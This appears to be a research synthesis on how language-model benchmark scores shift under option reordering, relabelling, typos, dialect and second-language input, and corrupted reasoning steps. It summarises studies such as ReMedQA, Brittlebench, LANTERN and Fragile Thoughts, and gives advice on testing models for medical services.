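A mid-sized model's average can stay steady even when its individual answers change with the order of the options. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a test of social bias in which one option is "unknown", and rotated that option through three positions. Testing only one order would have misstated the model's average rate of choosing "unknown" by just 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer on 7.8% of the items. In a medical service, a switch like this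 would decide whether a patient is given a diagnosis or told that the model is uncertain.

Shuffling the options does not remove clues in their content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal items without the questions, and placed the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. The average score across positions was within 2.2 points of the score in the printed order.

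### Seven versions of each medical question

Cocchieri and colleagues combined several of these changes in ReMedQA. They took items from MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and six medical subjects of MMLU. GPT-4.1 rewrote each question to make sense without options, and the researchers dropped items for which this was impossible. That left 1,259 items from MedQA and 895 from MMLU, and they sampled 1,000 from MedMCQA.

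Each item has seven versions: the original, one with the correct option at D, one without labels, one with Roman numerals as labels, one in which the model must pick the three wrong options, one in which "None of the provided options" replaces the correct answer, and one that requires a free-response answer. Position D was chosen because it was the least common position for correct answers in MedQA and MedMCQA.

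These are the results for GPT-5-mini, the best of the 11 models.

| Version | Average of the three benchmarks | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 94.4% |
| Correct option at D | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| No labels | 89.3% | 93.1% |
| Roman numerals | 80.8% | 90.3% |
| Choose the wrong options | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| "None of the provided options" | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Free answer | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| Mean of the seven | 84.4% | 89.8% |
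| All-variants accuracy | 58.0% | 65.9% |

The model failed about 6 in 100 MedQA items in their original form, but it failed at least one version of 34 in 100.

The drop with Roman numerals is odd because Cocchieri and colleagues describe them as often the most stable format, and say that asking for the wrong options is a main cause of changed answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits that description, with 89.0% for Roman numerals and 82.2% for wrong options, but the three OpenAI models show the reverse. Either swapped rows in the OpenAI results or a real weakness in those models would explain this, so the 80.8% figure needs checking before it is relied on.

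The other models did worse, as the next table shows. Its last column leaves out the "none" version.

| Model | Mean accuracy | All-variants accuracy | Consistency rate | All-variants accuracy without "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.0% | 43.4% | 49.1% | 59.2% |
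| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| MediPhi (medical version) | 54.9% | 11.6% | 15.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| Med42 8B (medical version) | 58.0% | 12.9% | 19.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical version) | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 24.9% |

### How much of the drop is instability

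All-variants accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on the hardest version. For GPT-5-mini that is the "none" version, at 64.1%, so this change alone accounts for most of the fall from 84.4% to 58.0%. Without it, all-variants accuracy is 72.4%, and 81.9% on MedQA. When a model gave exactly two different answers to an item, the change usually came from the "none" version, the request for wrong options or the free answer, and less often from order or familiar labels. Moving the correct option to D lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by half a percentage point on average.

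The "none" result still shows a serious weakness. The statement replaced the correct option in every item, so a model could have scored 100% by always choosing it. GPT-5-mini got 35.9% of these items wrong, but only 14.2% wrong when it answered without options. So on at least 21.7% of the items, it answered correctly without options but chose a wrong option when the correct one was missing from the list.

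Whether medical training appears to help also depends on the "none" version. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that such training does not make models more robust. Across all seven versions, two of the three medical models did worse than the general models they were built from, and Med42 did better. With the "none" version excluded, all three did better. MedGemma got only 5.9% of the "none" items right, compared with 15.0% for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers suggest that medical training may teach models to assume that a correct answer is always on the list. This is more useful to a buyer than a general verdict on medical models because it gives them a specific situation to test.

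Each model answered each version once, and the reasoning models used their default sampling settings. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each of the seven versions correctly, its all-variants accuracy would be only about 70%. To limit costs, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with low reasoning effort and the GPT-OSS models with medium effort. Since more reasoning reduced instability in Zhang and colleagues' tests with meaningless text, the same models might do better on this test at the settings a medical service would use.

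Grading the free-answer version introduces some error. One model matched each answer to an option, and its matches agreed with people's on 95.5% of 300 samples. A second model judged the answers that matched no option, which made up at most about 10% of each benchmark. A medical expert found about 81% of these judgements fully correct and 7% partly acceptable. At that rate, the second model's errors would affect one or two items in a hundred, too few to explain the drop.

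ReMedQA also tests models on the answer options alone, without the question. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B typically scored 40 to 50%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. In one case, the options were a foot brace, two operations and "reassurance". GPT-5-mini inferred that the question probably concerned an infant's foot deformity and correctly chose reassurance. In another, where the options were lengths of time, it reasoned from how long a muscle relaxant lasts and picked "3-4 mins", which happened to be right for a question about a dental gel. The prompt told the models that they had trained on the dataset and should recall the answer from memory, so the test encouraged recall as well as inference. When "none" replaced the correct option, GPT-5-mini's score fell to between 3.5% and 9.3%, depending on the benchmark.

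### Removing labels and matching answers by meaning

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) proposes a protocol that removes the option letters, whereas PriDe corrects for a preference among them. Every option starts with a dash. The model reasons in writing and then repeats the full text of its choice. A small program turns this text and each option into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selects the option whose list is most similar to that of the model's answer. The protocol doesn't require letter probabilities, and in a timing test it took about 3% longer than ordinary scoring.

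Nowak and colleagues first tested replacing the option letters with dashes and having models write out the full answer on 1,000 nonsense questions made of random words, with a random option marked as correct. No model should beat 25% on such questions, but the prompt also included five solved examples, which the researchers rearranged so that their correct answers were in the same position as the question's. With letters, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4%, and its reasoning explicitly mentioned the pattern in the examples. With dashes and full-text answers, it averaged 54.0%. Gemma 3 12B fell from 56.6% to 29.4%. Writing out the answer reduced the effect of the pattern more than replacing the letters did.

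They then tested 13 open models on five real benchmarks, again moving the correct answer through every position. The variance ratio is the variance of a model's accuracy across these orders under the new protocol, divided by the variance with letters, so a value below 1 means accuracy varies less under the new protocol. The accuracies below are averaged over the 13 models and all orders.

| Benchmark | Variance ratio | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy with dashes |
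|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 | 79.3% | 74.7% |
| ARC | 0.33 | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| GPQA | 0.49 | 37.3% | 36.2% |
| INCLUDE (four European languages) | 0.23 | 67.6% | 64.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 | 49.7% | 46.0% |

The overall ratio is 0.33, which the researchers describe as a threefold reduction in variance with minimal loss of accuracy. Individual losses could be large, with GPT-OSS-20B losing 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 12 on MMLU-Pro. On CommonsenseQA, though, most of the loss seems to come from removing an unfair advantage. In the original order, where the examples did not point to the answer, the 13 models averaged 73.5% with letters and 74.0% with dashes.

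The same design makes 0.33 a poor estimate of the protocol's effect in an ordinary test. On every benchmark except GPQA, the answers in the solved examples moved with the correct answer to the question, so part of the variance with letter labels came from models copying the pattern. The examples in GPQA stayed fixed, so the reduction in variance there, about half, is a fairer estimate. On MMLU-Pro, variance did not fall overall. Many models did best in the original order under both protocols, and Nowak and colleagues say that their method exposes position bias but does not remove it.

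A model's average score can also become steadier without its individual answers becoming steadier. The researchers measured how often a model gave the same answer to an item when the options were reordered, and on most benchmarks this agreement was higher with letters than with dashes. They attribute that to the examples, which can make a model consistent for the wrong reason. On GPQA, however, agreement was higher with dashes for 10 of the 13 models. In medicine, someone should also check the matching by hand, because options such as "hyperkalaemia" and "hypokalaemia" look alike but mean opposite things.

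### Which variants to run and how to report them

For a test with four options, a reasonable set of versions is the four rotations of the original order plus one without labels, with everything else unchanged. Items need editing or removal if they have options such as "both A and B" or if rotation breaks a natural order. Leaving out solved examples is simplest. If the prompt needs them, their correct answers should be spread evenly over the positions and stay the same in every version.

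The tester should also run the original version five times. If the model gets 84% of the items right in all five identical runs and 82% right in all five variants, changing the order and labels adds little to the ordinary variation between runs. If it gets only 65% right in all five variants, the changes add a great deal. ReMedQA has no such baseline, so readers cannot tell how much of GPT-5-mini's 58.0% is sampling noise.

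Versions with "none of the provided options", requests for wrong options and free answers belong in the report under separate headings, each with its own accuracy. "None" should be correct in only some of the items, as in Raman and colleagues' design. A report would then contain:

- accuracy for each version, and for each position of the correct answer
- all-variants accuracy and the consistency rate for the order and label changes alone, with the number of versions
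- the number of flips in each direction, next to the number between identical runs
- the model's settings, and the share of responses that the scoring program could not read.

The strongest models now handle reordering well, so a small check is enough for a patient service, and the money is better spent on testing free-text answers and questions in patients' own words. The full set of checks makes sense when the product itself presents choices, for example when a doctor asks the model to pick from several suspected diagnoses. The "none" version then matters more than any change of order.

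## Adding typos and other noise to the question

Reordering and relabelling the options leaves the wording of the question unchanged. Patients type their own questions, often on a phone, and make mistakes that exam questions don't contain. A noise test adds such mistakes to benchmark questions and measures how much accuracy falls.

### Building a noise test

The tester first chooses the types of error. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses four that studies of typing have identified: hitting a neighbouring key, adding a letter, leaving one out, and swapping two adjacent letters. Other tests split words in two, run words together, delete common short words, or add stray spaces and quotation marks.

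The tester then sets a rate, usually the share of words that receive an error. Here is the MedQA case shortened to 30 words, first without errors and then with errors in 3, 9 and 15 words.

| Words with an error | Question |
|---|---|
| None | A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. His urine contains many white blood cells, but a culture grows no bacteria. What is the most likely cause? |
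| 10% | A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinatoin for three days. His urine contans many white blood cells, but a culture grows no bacteria. What is the most likley cause? |
| 30% | A 27-year-old man has had paon on urinatoin for three dys. His urine contans many whute blood cellls, but a cultrue grows no bactreia. What is the most likley cause? |
| 50% | A 27-year-old msn has had paon on urinatoin for three dys. His urnie contans mnay whute vlood cellls, but a cultrue grwos no bactreia. What is the most likley csuse? |

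Some studies count letters instead of words, which gives a much lower percentage for the same noise. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, an online report of an experiment with Claude models, includes a 24-word sample. At a "typo rate" of 4%, three of the words are misspelled, and at 16%, half are. The report puts the human typo rate at about 3%, which on this scale is roughly one word in ten. Text messages have more nonstandard spellings, about a quarter of all words, according to research cited in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026). That paper treats noise in about 30% of the text as closest to what users write.

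Adding noise to a question must not change its correct answer. If a program that deletes common words removed "no" from "grows no bacteria", the MedQA case would point to an ordinary bacterial infection. Romanou and colleagues checked the four changes in Brittlebench most likely to cause such problems: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 compared 2,400 noisy questions with the originals and found five that had lost essential information, for example because noise broke up the phrase "greater than". On a smaller sample, three experts agreed with GPT-5's judgments 94% of the time. But the experts saw the clean question beside the noisy one, which makes misspelled words easier to read. A stricter check would give people only the noisy version and ask them to answer it.

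The tester runs the same items with and without noise, so that differences in difficulty between items cannot affect the comparison. Some tests add noise to the question but not to the answer options. A model can then use the options to work out a garbled word, which it cannot do with a patient's message, because the message has no options. Such a test may therefore understate how much noise affects the model in use.

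### Brittlebench's results

Romanou and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested eight models on MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). They made four kinds of change:

- Word-level changes add typos, delete common words, merge or split words, or insert spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
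- Augmentation adds a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question with GPT-4o.

The noise is heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, as in the last row of the example, and a 30% chance of a split or merge. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over the six benchmarks for four of the models. A negative number is a gain.

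| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 66.4% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
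| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Emotional phrase | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Worst of three paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The paper's main comparison uses the word-level change that lowered each model's score the most, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Claude's figure comes from runs of up to ten spaces, which few patients would type, while GPT-5's comes from typos. The 95% intervals are wide (4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5) because the losses differed a great deal between benchmarks. These results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 is more sensitive to noise.

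GPT-5 also lost about four points or more from changes that barely affected the other models, such as an added emotional phrase or a paraphrase, so something other than difficulty with misspelled words may have lowered its scores in these runs. Romanou and colleagues allowed it only minimal reasoning, so they treat its results as a lower bound on its ability.

Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest average loss was 21.6 points, when quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. With solved examples, its accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Blind guessing would score roughly 20 to 25% on these benchmarks, so a model that scores 10.7% is probably failing to give an answer the scoring program can read. This drop is therefore weak evidence about whether quotation marks make the model worse at medicine or logic.

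### Changes in ranking

A buyer who compares models needs to know whether noise changes which one is best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change to the questions, and a single change altered the order in 63% of cases. That figure includes small reorderings, such as two closely matched models swapping places. They also calculated rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks.

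Averages over all six benchmarks are more stable than results on any one of them. Adding typos lowers each model's average by seven to nine points but doesn't change the order of the six models. Adding quotation marks moves Qwen3 8B from second place to third, behind the smaller Qwen3 4B. A buyer can put more trust in a lead that holds across several benchmarks than in a lead on MMLU alone.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

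The prompt share of variance was about half for most of the open-weight models and lower, but still more than a quarter, for the two commercial models. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty between items accounted for most of the variation on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to the prompt.

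These shares are upper bounds. The researchers ran each variant only once, so the formula also counts chance differences between runs as effects of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at a temperature of zero, so chance probably contributed less to its share than it would for a model that samples its answers.

The shares also depend on the changes the researchers chose. Heavier noise raises them, and so do unreadable answers, which count as wrong. A share of one half therefore does not mean that half of a model's errors with patients would come from how the patients type. The share can also miss instability, because it stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. A switch from syphilis to lupus would matter to a patient even if both diagnoses were wrong.

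### Combined noise and written reasoning

Real messages often contain several kinds of error. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU questions altered in two ways at once. Some pairs of changes lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. The order of the changes also mattered, and the two rarely cancelled each other out. They tested pairs on only one fairly small model and one benchmark, so the effect may differ in size for a frontier model.

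Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason in writing hardly reduced its sensitivity to typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Its accuracy fell by 2.79 points without written reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). GPT-5 also graded the quality of one model's reasoning and gave it slightly lower marks when the question was noisy, which may explain why reasoning helped so little.

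These drops are smaller than the ones in the table, and the starting accuracy is much higher. The analysis leaves out questions where the scoring program could not extract an answer, and MMLU probably dominates it because it has by far the most questions. The researchers' standard prompt also let models reason before answering, so if they used it in both conditions, the two differed less than their names suggest. Reasoning made a much larger difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests with meaningless text, but they measured changes on individual questions, which an average drop can hide.

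### Small models at three typo rates

Heavy noise produces large drops, but a buyer also needs results at rates closer to ordinary typing. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested 12 open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters at the three rates in the example above. They added typos, doubled a letter or removed a letter, and left the answer options unchanged. The average losses on MMLU, in percentage points, were:

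| Error | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letters | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letters | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

When half of the words have typos, scores fall about as much as those of the open models in Brittlebench. When one word in ten has a typo, they fall about a quarter as much. Doubled letters do the least damage, probably because the whole word is still there.

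Phi-4, the most accurate model, scored 76.9% on clean questions and lost 6.8 points at the highest typo rate. Gemma 7B scored 61.8% and lost only 3.4 points, but Phi-4 was still more accurate at every rate. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, 10.6 points, and Kodavali and Singh suggest that this is because its synthetic and filtered training text contained few misspelled words. They found no clear trend on GPQA, where most of the models scored little above chance and so their accuracy had little room to fall.

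### When noise raises a score

In LANTERN, Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on the clean version of MMLU-Pro and 22.2% when one word in ten had a typo. The clean score is too low to be a fair measure of what the model knew, because blind guessing among ten options scores about 10%. Kodavali and Singh describe the model as more robust than others on this benchmark, but a fault in the scoring or the prompt of the clean run is a more likely explanation for the gap. As the typo rate rose from 10% to 50%, the model's accuracy fell slightly, as one would expect.

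The experiment with Claude models found the cause of a similar reversal. The experimenters added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, with hidden reasoning switched off. As the typo rate rose to 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9%, while that of the smaller Claude Haiku rose by 22%. Haiku's answers also became shorter, which was evidence against the experimenters' first explanation, that harder text made it put in more effort. Other small models did not improve, and Haiku got worse on GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard.

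The typos improved Haiku's score because the grading program read only the last block of code in each response. Haiku often wrote several blocks, and the typos made it switch to a single block about 20% of the time. When the experimenters graded every block, the improvement disappeared. Changing only the grading raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%.

Scoring faults can also exaggerate a loss, and testers are less likely to question a loss because they expect one. Romanou and colleagues report that Qwen3 32B fell from 65.1% to 20.5% on GSM8K when they padded the prompt, which they interpret as unstable reasoning. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured 95.6% for the same model on clean GSM8K questions. Differences in settings or answer extraction must account for much of the gap between the 65.1% and 95.6% scores, and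 they may also account for part of the drop. On HumanEval, word-level noise cut the model's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right.

A tester should therefore read a sample of responses from both the clean and the noisy runs and report the share of unreadable answers in each. This matters most when noise improves a score or when either score is below chance.

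### Simulated typos and real ones

Programs that change letters at random produce errors that people seldom make. Zhao and colleagues built a more realistic program, MulTypo, which uses the keyboard layout, swaps adjacent letters only if different hands type them, and makes more errors in longer words. Raters judged 15 English sentences from each method and, on average, found the typos natural in 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of those with random errors.

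The researchers then compared both methods with real misspellings collected from Wikipedia's edit history. They tested Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi. The table gives its average scores on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, and on a multilingual set of school mathematics problems.

| Source of the typos | MMMLU, 10% | MMMLU, 40% | Mathematics, 10% | Mathematics, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
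| Random changes | 35.7 | 33.2 | 46.9 | 26.0 |
| Real misspellings | 37.8 | 33.9 | 53.3 | 36.2 |
| MulTypo | 43.4 | 37.5 | 53.8 | 42.7 |

Real misspellings did less damage than random changes but more than MulTypo's simulated errors, even though MulTypo's errors looked natural to people. Tests that use random changes therefore probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary typing errors. MulTypo never alters numbers, which may help to explain its small effect in mathematics.

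The real misspellings are only partly realistic. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected them from Wikipedia edits that replaced a word with one that differed by a single letter. Some of these edits changed the meaning instead of correcting a typo. The researchers also inserted the misspellings into clean sentences at random, so the misspelled sentences were artificial. Nine older models, with up to 13 billion parameters, lost an average of 2.3 to 4.3 points on three language tasks. None of these tests covers phone keyboards, where autocorrect can replace a misspelled symptom with a different, correctly spelled word.

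### Dialect, second-language writing and speech

The way people write also varies with their dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used grammatical rules to rewrite benchmark questions in six varieties of English. For example, "She is always studying" became "She always be studying" in African American English. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% on MMLU in standard American English, 69.2% in African American English and 68.7% in Singaporean English.

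More answers changed than these averages suggest. Of the questions GPT-4o mini got right in standard English, it got 7.7% wrong in African American English and 11.2% wrong in Singaporean English. Some of those changes may be due to chance, and gains on other questions offset many of them in the average. Chicano English had the lowest average, at 65.4%, but that covers only the 6,772 questions that the rules could alter, compared with 11,672 for standard English. The altered questions may be harder. Of the questions the model got right in standard English, it got only 4.8% wrong in Chicano English, the smallest loss.

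Programs that rewrite text by rule capture only part of a dialect. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) compares 1,216 reasoning prompts that people wrote in African American English with versions in standard English. Models did worse on the human-written dialect prompts, and adding typical features of the dialect by program lowered performance less. The programmed test therefore understates the problem, whereas random typos overstate it. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes a study in which models did consistently worse on natural conversations in Indian English than on those in US English.

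People who write in a second language make other kinds of mistakes. In collections of learners' English, corrections to articles and other determiners, prepositions, verbs and spelling make up 37 to 43% of the total, according to *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026). A test that only changes letters misses most of these mistakes. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) simulates phonetic spellings, awkward phrases and overly casual language separately, and uses random letter changes as a control.

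*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), the largest recent study of second-language writing, covers whole requests to chatbots. It used Qwen3 32B to translate real prompts by Chinese users into English at different levels of fluency, and tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 of these translations. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but their replies to less fluent prompts were worse. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a reply score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, on a five-point scale. For comparison, replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

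This is closer to ordinary use than an exam question, but a model still wrote the English. The least fluent versions could also be vague and poorly developed, so some of the loss may come from missing information. People who compared 100 translations with the originals gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The tasks were about writing, such as drafting letters and summarising text, so we cannot use the figures to predict how often a model would misdiagnose a patient who writes in a second language.

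Researchers have given less attention to errors from speech recognition and scanned documents. *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (2023) imitated speech recognition by removing or replacing words, and scanning by adding visual errors to the text. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes a better method, in which researchers ran real speech through a recogniser, studied its mistakes and reproduced them in prompts. Typo tests are a poor substitute because a speech recogniser's mistakes are usually correctly spelled words. If it turns "no fever" into "now fever", or one drug into another with a similar name, the prompt may contain no sign of the error.

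None of these studies tests a current frontier model on both patients' own messages and corrected copies. A medical service could compile these pairs from its records, with patients' consent. Clinicians would correct the spelling and grammar without adding medical details, and the model would answer each version several times.

### Evidence that large models cope with common noise

Language models learn from web text full of mistakes, and *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* (2024) argues that this gives them some protection against minor irregularities. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was the most resilient model in earlier tests and approached human performance on misspelled text. In the experiment with Claude models, most were fairly stable at the human typo rate of about 3% of letters.

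Zhuo and colleagues found that some models can read text with far more noise than any patient would produce. They inserted an invisible character after every letter, space and punctuation mark in GSM8K questions, a method originally meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and it still scored 70.6% with three invisible characters in each place. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one character and to 2.2% with three. The Llama models could hardly read the noisy text. Within each family, larger models did better.

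These results are good evidence that a strong model can recover a question from a badly damaged input. They are weaker evidence about typos, because the damaged inputs still contained every original letter in the right order. A typo can remove or replace letters, and in medicine the names of two drugs or two conditions can differ by a single letter.

Larger models also handled simulated typos better, though not in every family. When Zhao and colleagues put typos in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Scores fell less in English than in most other languages. Across all tasks in English, the Gemma models scored slightly higher with typos than without, while Qwen3's score fell from 62.3 to 58.8. In Bengali, it fell from 38.3 to 31.6.

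The optimistic and pessimistic studies differ largely because they add different amounts of noise. Typos in one word in ten usually lower English scores by a few points or less, even for small models. The large drops in Brittlebench come from noise in up to half the words. Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos only for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, whose accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites drops of 20 to 33% to argue that people without lawyers will get worse answers, but those figures come from a study of 2023 models. For a patient service that uses a frontier model, a few typos are probably less dangerous than missing details.

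Even a small loss of accuracy can matter when a service relies on the model's confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines systems that accept a model's decision only when its confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen on clean text so that 95% of accepted decisions are right. Noise in 10 to 20% of words lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. But the model made some of the new errors with high confidence, so they passed the threshold and accuracy among accepted decisions fell below 95%. A medical service that sends only low-confidence cases to a nurse therefore needs to set its threshold using messages that contain the typos its patients make.

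## Disturbing the reasoning steps

A model that writes out its reasoning takes its own earlier steps as input along with the question, so a mistake in one step can make every later step wrong. Testers can therefore keep the question the same, corrupt the reasoning, and see whether the model recovers.

### A right letter after a wrong step

Suppose an exam question asks how much paracetamol syrup to give a child who weighs 18 kg. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram, and 5 ml of syrup contains 120 mg. The options are (A) 5 ml, (B) 11 ml, (C) 18 ml and (D) 27 ml. The child needs 18 × 15 = 270 mg, which is 11.25 ml, so the answer is B. A model that writes 18 × 15 = 260 gets 10.8 ml and also chooses B. Both responses get full marks. But if another program copies the dose in milligrams into the child's record, the second response makes that record wrong.

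The options hide the error because the model only has to pick the one nearest to its own result. It can also reach the right letter by ruling out the others, as Balepur and colleagues saw in models' reasoning. A correct answer can also hide an error when no options are given. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which a wrong equation gives x = −827 and the next line gives x = 73, the correct answer.

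Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for such errors in 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the argument for the answer still held, because the model had repaired the error or made it on a path it abandoned (8 cases), made a false side remark (7), or made a slip too small to affect the result (7). The argument failed in the other two. One question asked how many values in a certain series lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of the values, about 11.79 and 11.85, were equal, but its count was right because both are below 14.

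The researchers used free-answer questions to limit lucky guesses, so the share could be higher on a multiple-choice test. The people and models who labelled the errors also knew the correct answers, which may have led them to miss some subtle faults. Even so, a right answer from a strong model usually came with a sound argument, though the exceptions can't be identified from the score.

### How the test works

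The tester takes the first few steps of a correct solution, inserts one fault, and lets the model continue. The model also continues from the undamaged steps, for comparison. Applied to the syrup problem, five common faults look like this:

| Fault | What the model continues from |
|---|---|
| None | 18 × 15 mg = 270 mg. |
| Wrong calculation | 18 × 15 mg = 430 mg. |
| Changed unit | 18 × 15 mg = 270,000 micrograms. |
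| Skipped step | 18 × 15 mg = 270 mg. Therefore, the answer is: |
| False remark | 18 × 15 mg = 270 mg. The author of the problem thinks 18 × 15 = 90. |
| Redundant step | 18 × 15 mg = 270 mg. Many children prefer syrup to tablets. |

The loss is the accuracy after undamaged steps minus the accuracy after damaged ones. For each item, the tester should also record whether the model carried the error forward (430 mg gives 17.9 ml and option C), corrected it in writing, or gave the right answer without mentioning it.

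### Thirteen models and five faults

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted these five faults into solutions to GSM8K problems. These problems are not multiple choice, since the model must write the answer, a whole number, itself. The table gives the loss in percentage points, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed unit | False remark | Skipped step | Redundant step |
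|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 29 | 6 | 2 | 10 | −3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
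| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 18.0 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Size helps most with wrong calculations. Within the Mistral family, the loss falls from 58 points to 29 and then 8 as the models get larger. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in size is associated with a loss about 17 points smaller for wrong calculations, 3 to 4 points smaller for changed units, false remarks and skipped steps, and barely smaller for redundant steps. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to assume sizes for the closed models, such as a trillion parameters for GPT-4o mini.

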